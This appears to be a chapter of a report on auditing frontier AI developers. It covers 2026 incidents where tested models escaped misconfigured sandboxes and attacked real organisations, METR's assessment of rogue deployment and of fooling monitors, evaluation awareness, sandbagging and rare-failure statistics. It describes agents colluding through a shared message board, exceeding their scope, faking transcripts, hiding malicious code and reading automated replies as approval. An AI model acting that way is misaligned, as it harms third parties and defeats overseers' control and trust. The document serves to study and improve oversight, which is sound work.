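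In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published harmful software on the open internet, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

OpenAI (2026) describes its own case similarly. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them access, and one model attacked a website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, adds, citing an unnamed source, that Muse Spark 1.1 changed the hacked company's internal systems.

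Google was the last of the four companies to disclose its incidents publicly. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google's incidents took place in May, and that Irregular confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July.

Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January but went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found three within two days. It first managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

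Anthropic found the January incident in August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. This work exposed a gap in the company's first search, which had covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of others that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

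Reviewing a sample of the records would probably not have been enough to find the three incidents disclosed in July, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06), and a 10% sample would have missed them all about half the time. Irregular reports a similar problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of attacks that the models were allowed to carry out.

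### One fault or several

Irregular describes the disclosures as one issue that originated in a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The incidents may still have shared a fault in internet access.

Irregular has not given a clear count either. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the firm would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. The Record pointed out that Irregular's later post used terms such as "a handful" instead of a total. Google's confirmation followed in September.

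Constantin argues that a single misconfigured environment is mainly a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four separate losses of control would have revealed more about the models. This is largely right. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. When four developers rely on one testing firm, its mistakes can affect all of them. One benefit was that the firm could warn its other clients once it knew about the fault.

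The models' behaviour also mattered. Irregular argues that the case involving the real domain shows nothing particularly notable about any model, because the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. That argument is about ability, whereas Anthropic's September report focuses more on recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have reduced the harm, even with the internet connection left open.

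### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation and built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices, and outside tests then resumed.

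Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The live monitors caught them reliably. Separate monitors that read the chain of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

Newer models also did better in a simulated replica of the exercise, though not well enough to make isolation less important. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% each for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are difficult to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

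Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review of what models do during tests, has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and plans to publish a paper on good practice. Semafor reports that it has also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. This is the safest choice for outsiders, but Irregular itself argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Tests in a sealed environment might therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

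OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access or reduced safeguards, and handles monitoring and incidents. Meta said in August that it was investigating. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked in a letter about Meta's containment and monitoring, and about how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. How a company authorises such tests deserves attention in any audit, because whoever decides that a model is safe to test without its usual protections needs to know whether the environment is really sealed.

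### Checks before a test runs

The checklist below draws mainly on the practices Anthropic now asks of outside testers and on the faults behind these incidents. The tester and the developer should each confirm every item before a cybersecurity test begins, and record who checked it.

1. **Verified network isolation.** Someone should test every possible route to the internet before each evaluation, because a written configuration may be wrong or out of date. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own API, with the access keys stored outside the test environment. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report any escape. If a test needs internet access, as in the UK AI Security Institute's deliberately connected tests, the two sides must first decide whether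 they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area.

2. **Permitted targets.** The prompt should list what the model may attack, what it may do and what is off limits. It should give boundaries as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because a statement such as "you have no internet access" may turn out to be false. The tester should check fictional company names against real domains again before each run, since people register new domains all the time. The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution within the permitted area. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular sometimes sets models impossible tasks and scores the techniques they try. Anthropic warns that agents often look elsewhere when they can't complete a task, so a test of this kind needs especially strong containment.

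3. **Live monitoring.** A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run, and whoever sets it up should give it the list of permitted targets. Without that list it can't easily separate an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. It should not depend on the model's own account of whether the environment is real.

4. **Authority to stop.** The monitor should be able to end a run automatically, and a named person at both the tester and the developer should be able to do so without the other's permission. Someone must be available for the whole test, including overnight. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there was time to intervene. The model also needs a way to quit. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

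5. **A duty to notify.** The contract should set deadlines for telling the developer, the affected organisations and any other clients who use the same test environment. Hurel and colleagues recommend notification agreements between evaluators and developers, but an organisation that a model has attacked is not a party to those agreements and may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. For an organisation with an intruder in its systems, three days is a long time, so the deadline for contacting it should be in hours.

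## Testing for security risks that the developer has missed

An auditor who repeats a developer's tests can find mistakes in them, but is unlikely to find a risk that the tests never covered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the same model that gave different results. In OpenAI's test, Astra worked on extremely difficult hacking exercises and could have cheated by attacking a nearby system that was off limits, but it never did. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a situation in which earlier attempts at an exercise had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets such as open-source software projects.

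Both results can be right. OpenAI acknowledges that its test involved only two off-limits services and that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks. The institute's result depended heavily on the instructions. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. An auditor therefore needs to vary the situation as well as repeat each test.

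### What outsiders notice and what they lack

A developer's testers know which attacks the safeguards are meant to stop, so they may test mainly for those. Outside auditors start from different assumptions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, rerunning a developer's tests often reveals errors in the original set-up, or shows that small changes in wording alter the results. The Forum represents developers, so it has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their tests.

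Outside testers also have no stake in the release date. Developer staff who report a serious problem a week before launch could delay their own release, but an outside tester loses nothing by reporting it, as long as its income doesn't depend on the result.

However, outsiders know less about the company. They may mistake a harmless quirk for a weakness, or overlook a system that nobody mentioned. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. He says an auditor with a million documents may get no more done than one with none.

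Third-party auditors also lack time. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Apollo ran one scenario 30,000 times, but concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short.

### From threat model to severity rating

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, what access they would have and how the harm would happen. For an AI agent that writes code for the developer's engineers, one threat is that the agent uses login details it was never given to reach a system outside its task. The threat model should include overeagerness as well as scheming, because OpenAI finds that misbehaviour during coding generally comes from eagerness to finish and a loose reading of instructions.

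The auditor then chooses configurations that resemble real use, with the same model version, tools and permissions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in the role of a research assistant inside a frontier AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. OpenAI built a simulation from 54,218 of its own staff's past tasks. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. An auditor with access to the logs could do the same with a random sample of them.

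Next, the auditor tries to draw out everything the model can do. A poor score may only mean that the tester gave bad instructions or too little time, so the auditor should try several sets of instructions, allow repeated attempts and use the highest reasoning setting. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing a version with limited safety training may also help. The auditor needs to know whether the coding agent can find and use a stray password when told to, and whether it does so unasked.

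Tests with safeguards on and off show how much each safeguard contributes. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An auditor could not have relied on the older model's result to predict how well the policy would protect the new one, although Astra also had less room to improve.

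The auditor should also search the logs of real use, since they may contain failures that no tester imagined. There are usually too many logs to read, so a second model can flag suspicious runs. The auditor should write the search criteria independently and read some unflagged runs to see what the search misses. A lower total number of flags can hide an increase in one category. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but more for searching for login details, which is the behaviour that matters in this example.

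A person should confirm each flag before it counts as a finding. OpenAI reports that its monitor has assigned the highest severity level only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. The reviewer should read the whole record, find out what permission the agent had and run the task again. One repeat may not be enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, disagreed with the majority verdict from 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Anthropic's alignment researchers also ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would act the same way outside a test.

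Finally, the auditor rates severity. OpenAI uses a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4.

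This scale is more useful for tracking a model's intentions than for a security audit. Under OpenAI's definitions, an agent that accidentally destroyed a whole database would rate no higher than one that uploaded a single sensitive file to an unapproved service. An auditor should rate the possible damage separately from the motive, and record whether existing safeguards would have prevented the damage.

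### Auditing information security

In an information security audit, the auditor examines the company's computers and staff. The audit includes a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into agreed systems with the owner's permission. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with such testers under carefully controlled terms. A test that finds no way in is limited evidence of security, because the testers may have had only two weeks and been barred from some systems, while a real thief would face neither limit.

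To check how well model weights are protected, the auditor first needs to find every copy, including backups, old checkpoints and those on machines that run the model for customers. For each copy, the auditor asks who can read it, who holds the encryption keys and whether anyone would notice a large transfer. OpenAI says it now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them. Encryption protects stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the auditor must also examine the running machines.

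Insiders can often bypass the outer defences. The auditor can give a tester an ordinary employee's account and see how close the tester gets to the model weights. The auditor can then compare the list of people who are able to copy the weights with the list of people whose jobs require it.

Auditors should also check what AI agents can access, because a company could have strict rules for its employees and still leave its model weights within reach of their agents. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission. In another task, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed software releases only from a reviewed branch of the code.

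The auditor also needs criteria for deciding how much protection is enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the leading cyber powers, such as a state intelligence service.
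- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

These levels make a developer's claim that its weights are secure specific enough for an auditor to test. For SL2 or SL3, a good commercial team can imitate much of what the attacker would do. No commercial team has the resources of a major intelligence service, so its failure to break in would be weak evidence of security at SL4 or SL5, and the auditor has to rely more on examining the design of the defences.

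### How much a clean result proves

The earlier example of 300 harmful requests without a success gave an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. The general formula comes from the chance of seeing no failures. If each independent run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

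For a product that handles 100,000 runs a day, even a low bound can allow many failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. The test simply can't rule out anything below it.

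An auditor planning a test can use the same equation to work out how many runs to make. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, the auditor needs:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, this comes to about 2,995 runs. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation.

A small test can miss rare misbehavior. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60). GPT-5.6 Sol did the same thing in 36 of 100 runs, so a very small test would have exposed it.

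As failures become rarer, counting them soon takes too many runs to be practical. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked a small model to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model wrote the insecure version so rarely that 2,000 runs typically contained none, either before or after the researchers trained it to write secure code. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had helped.

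Their second method takes less computation. It makes the failure more common, measures how often it happens, and uses the result to estimate the failure rate of the trained model. For each possible next token, or piece of text, the researchers calculate how much safety training changed the log-probability. They then reverse that change by more than its full amount, which produces a model worse than the one before safety training. In the coding example, this model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. The researchers also use the probabilities of those failing answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes as the reversal grows stronger, so they can extend the trend back to the trained model.

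Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute. Direct measurement would need far more labelled runs, but the estimates depend on the trend holding over a range where nobody has measured it. The auditor also needs both versions of the model and their full next-token probabilities, which ordinary API access doesn't provide. The method only estimates the rate of a failure that someone has already specified, so it can't discover new kinds of failure.

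### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formulas assume that runs are independent and that the test resembles real use. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs are not always independent. Repeating one prompt 300 times also gives little information about failure rates on other prompts. Estimating the failure rate in real use requires a random sample of real tasks, because more runs of an unrepresentative test reduce the random error but not the bias.

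Even a careful simulation differs from the original. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, the model picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a perfect simulation. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell them apart. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model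 did best.

Asking a model whether it is being tested measures its ability to recognize a test, but a model with that ability may not think about tests unless asked. Many evaluators therefore count how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo measured a rate of 41.1% for Astra at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

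A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate at which the models spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who looked only at spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

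Reading the model's internal activity might solve this problem, but current methods are not reliable enough. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without revealing that recognition in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods that had no information about what the symbol meant, and none consistently beat chance. However, some of the detectors' apparent errors may come from faulty labels, because the symbol almost never appeared in one set of agent scenarios where the original model had mentioned being evaluated in 13.5% of runs.

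It is also uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that found only a limited effect in open-weight models, and others that found more refusals or fewer covert actions when models reasoned about being tested. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the test overstates the danger.

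An auditor can set aside the runs in which the model mentions a test, but the smaller sample weakens the statistics. If half of 300 clean runs contain such a mention, the remaining 150 give an upper bound of about 2%. The model could still have recognized the test in those runs without saying so, and this could have affected its behavior. OpenAI ran a similar check on its simulated staff tasks and found that Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that stated awareness alone explains the improvement.

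The auditor's identity can also influence the result. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as an AI researcher. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. But some coding tools put the user's email address into the text the model reads, so testing from accounts that don't reveal the auditor's employer is still an easy precaution.

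Editing a conversation can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some tests insert text into the model's earlier turns to see whether it continues a bad course of action. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of inserted passages that conflicted with its preferences. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning the insertion. A model may therefore do well on such a test partly because it rejects words it did not write.

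#### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, affects capability tests most directly because it can make a dangerous ability appear absent. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed to pursue a long-term goal. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when testers instructed it to, but this does not show that the model does so without instruction.

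Extra runs don't help if the model holds back in all of them. An auditor can give the model the same questions with and without mentioning what a high score would lead to, and compare the results. A large difference would be a warning sign. Finding no large difference would be weaker evidence that the model isn't holding back, since it could suspect a test in both versions.

#### Interacting agents and later updates

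Tests of single agents can miss failures that spread. If one agent in 1,000 discovers a way around a restriction and posts it where the others can read it, the failures are no longer independent, and the daily total could be far higher than the formula gives. OpenAI tested whether agents would follow improper instructions on a simulated message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI had noticed internally that agents working for the same user in the same coding environment communicated with each other, and its measurements did not cover this. An auditor should test groups of agents with the communication channels they would have in real use, and count each group as one run.

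The statistics also apply only to the version tested. Because the system's configuration may have changed, an auditor can't safely add 300 clean runs from last month to 300 from today and claim 600. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes between reviews.

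## What outside investigations have found

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whole companies over a fixed period and planned to repeat the exercise. Two other efforts from 2026 also produced detailed findings: the outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and a series of cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### METR's assessment of four companies

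METR investigated whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

The pilot had four phases, according to the report's executive summary. First, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report, which appeared in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right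 to approve it. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed approval for some evaluation reports.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It judged means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's June progress report states that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an opponent.

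The evidence on agents' motives came from public documents, incidents that companies had reported privately to METR, and cheating in METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. This behavior looks more like an excessive drive to complete tasks than a plan to escape.

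Some of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. Acting as a misaligned AI, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not see his notes and brainstorming, and METR believes they would have caught him almost immediately if they could. An AI model has to do its hardest reasoning in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

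That conclusion depends on the chain of thought remaining a fairly accurate record of the models' reasoning. METR had some technical evidence for this, because the models' architecture prevents them from doing long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

Based on this evidence, METR judged that small rogue deployments were plausible, though it did not claim to have found one. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

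METR is unusually open about the compromises it made:

- Any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the release of its information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
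- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR explains that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and it stands by its conclusions. The compromises still limit what readers can learn. A fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left without anyone outside knowing, which would make the industry look better than it is. Readers also can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, although METR found that quality varied. Neither the executive summary nor the progress report lists any change that a company made in response.

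### The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in

Wijk and Cotra also investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI originally invited them for two days at the end of July, then let them return twice in August, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

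OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's planned fixes.

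The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The main records they studied were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show what share of agents joined the attack, because it was likely to leave out those that didn't. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. On that visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of an agent, not a stage of a project as they had thought.

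#### How the attack developed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag". The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could download software through a shared package store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages in the store by creating folders whose names contained the text. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board.

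Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. They didn't simply submit the calculated flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags would probably have worked. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to replace their targets, alter their records or tamper with the scoring. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

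On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, gained the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved deeper into its systems. About 700 agents took part, and more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in quickly, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

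The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder summarised OpenAI's July account as saying that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Better protection of answer keys would have done little to stop agents that already believed their tasks were impossible, but removing impossible tasks might have taken away much of their reason to cheat.

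About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly run something else. All the faking the investigators found was small and obviously experimental. They could not rule out subtler cases, and a successful fake would be hard to find.

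#### How far to trust the account

The investigators checked their records by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. The agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the board before OpenAI copied it, so they could have altered messages, though the investigators considered this unlikely.

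A more serious gap was that the investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI, which described this research model as highly persistent, had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun it with altered evidence, the kind of experiment that had changed Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents. Their conclusions about motive rest largely on what the agents wrote at the time.

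Three people could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made several errors:

- One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
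- A third described an agent that had used stolen login details to propose a malicious code change under an innocent-looking label. It did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a further analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first account may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

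The last error is especially worrying because it could bias the conclusions in one direction. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the attackers' reasoning look more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models used in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

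After publication, Greenblatt wrote that the analysis agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reported. METR still thinks the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI help. Another developer's model could have checked part of the analysis, but only if OpenAI had let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts. The broad account of the attack is well supported, because the investigators could trace messages between the board and the transcripts. Individual anecdotes and estimates from automated classification deserve less confidence.

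OpenAI used the investigation in its own report on the incident. It also used what it had learned from the attack to build a new test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when they face difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI reported that, without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI does not credit the outside team with that test, and the team had no mandate to check whether the company's fixes worked.

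### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

#### Attacks on real people in July

AISI's most serious finding of the year came from one of its own tests, which went wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, which normally block help with cyberattacks. The public could not use the models in this form.

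In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

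Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, and the rest came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents reused its accounts and files. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

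The test conditions also contributed. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. These problems can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It had no live monitor designed to watch the test. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and told OpenAI on 3 August.

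AISI was investigating its own failure, so its account is not independent in the way the Hugging Face report was. It said it intended to have METR review the incident, and meanwhile it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. OpenAI's response was the promised review of outside testing that also covered the Irregular case.

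#### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This time the open-source projects and their maintainers were simulated, so no real system was at risk. The cyber classifiers were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people will install) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

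The 29.2% figure is higher than the 60 in 499 runs (about 12%) that OpenAI's system card reports for Astra, probably because the set-ups or ways of counting differed.

In the transcripts, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so an auditor who checked only whether a model asks for permission would have rated Astra the safest of the three.

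AISI considers the models' awareness of the simulation the main limitation. It concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them.

The result reverses the order of the two models in OpenAI's own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 48% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid situations like those in its test without changing how the model behaves in others. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, points out that OpenAI included the outside findings in the system card but not in its launch announcement, which used the 48% and 0% figures. A customer who read only the announcement would not have learned about the test in which Astra behaved worse.

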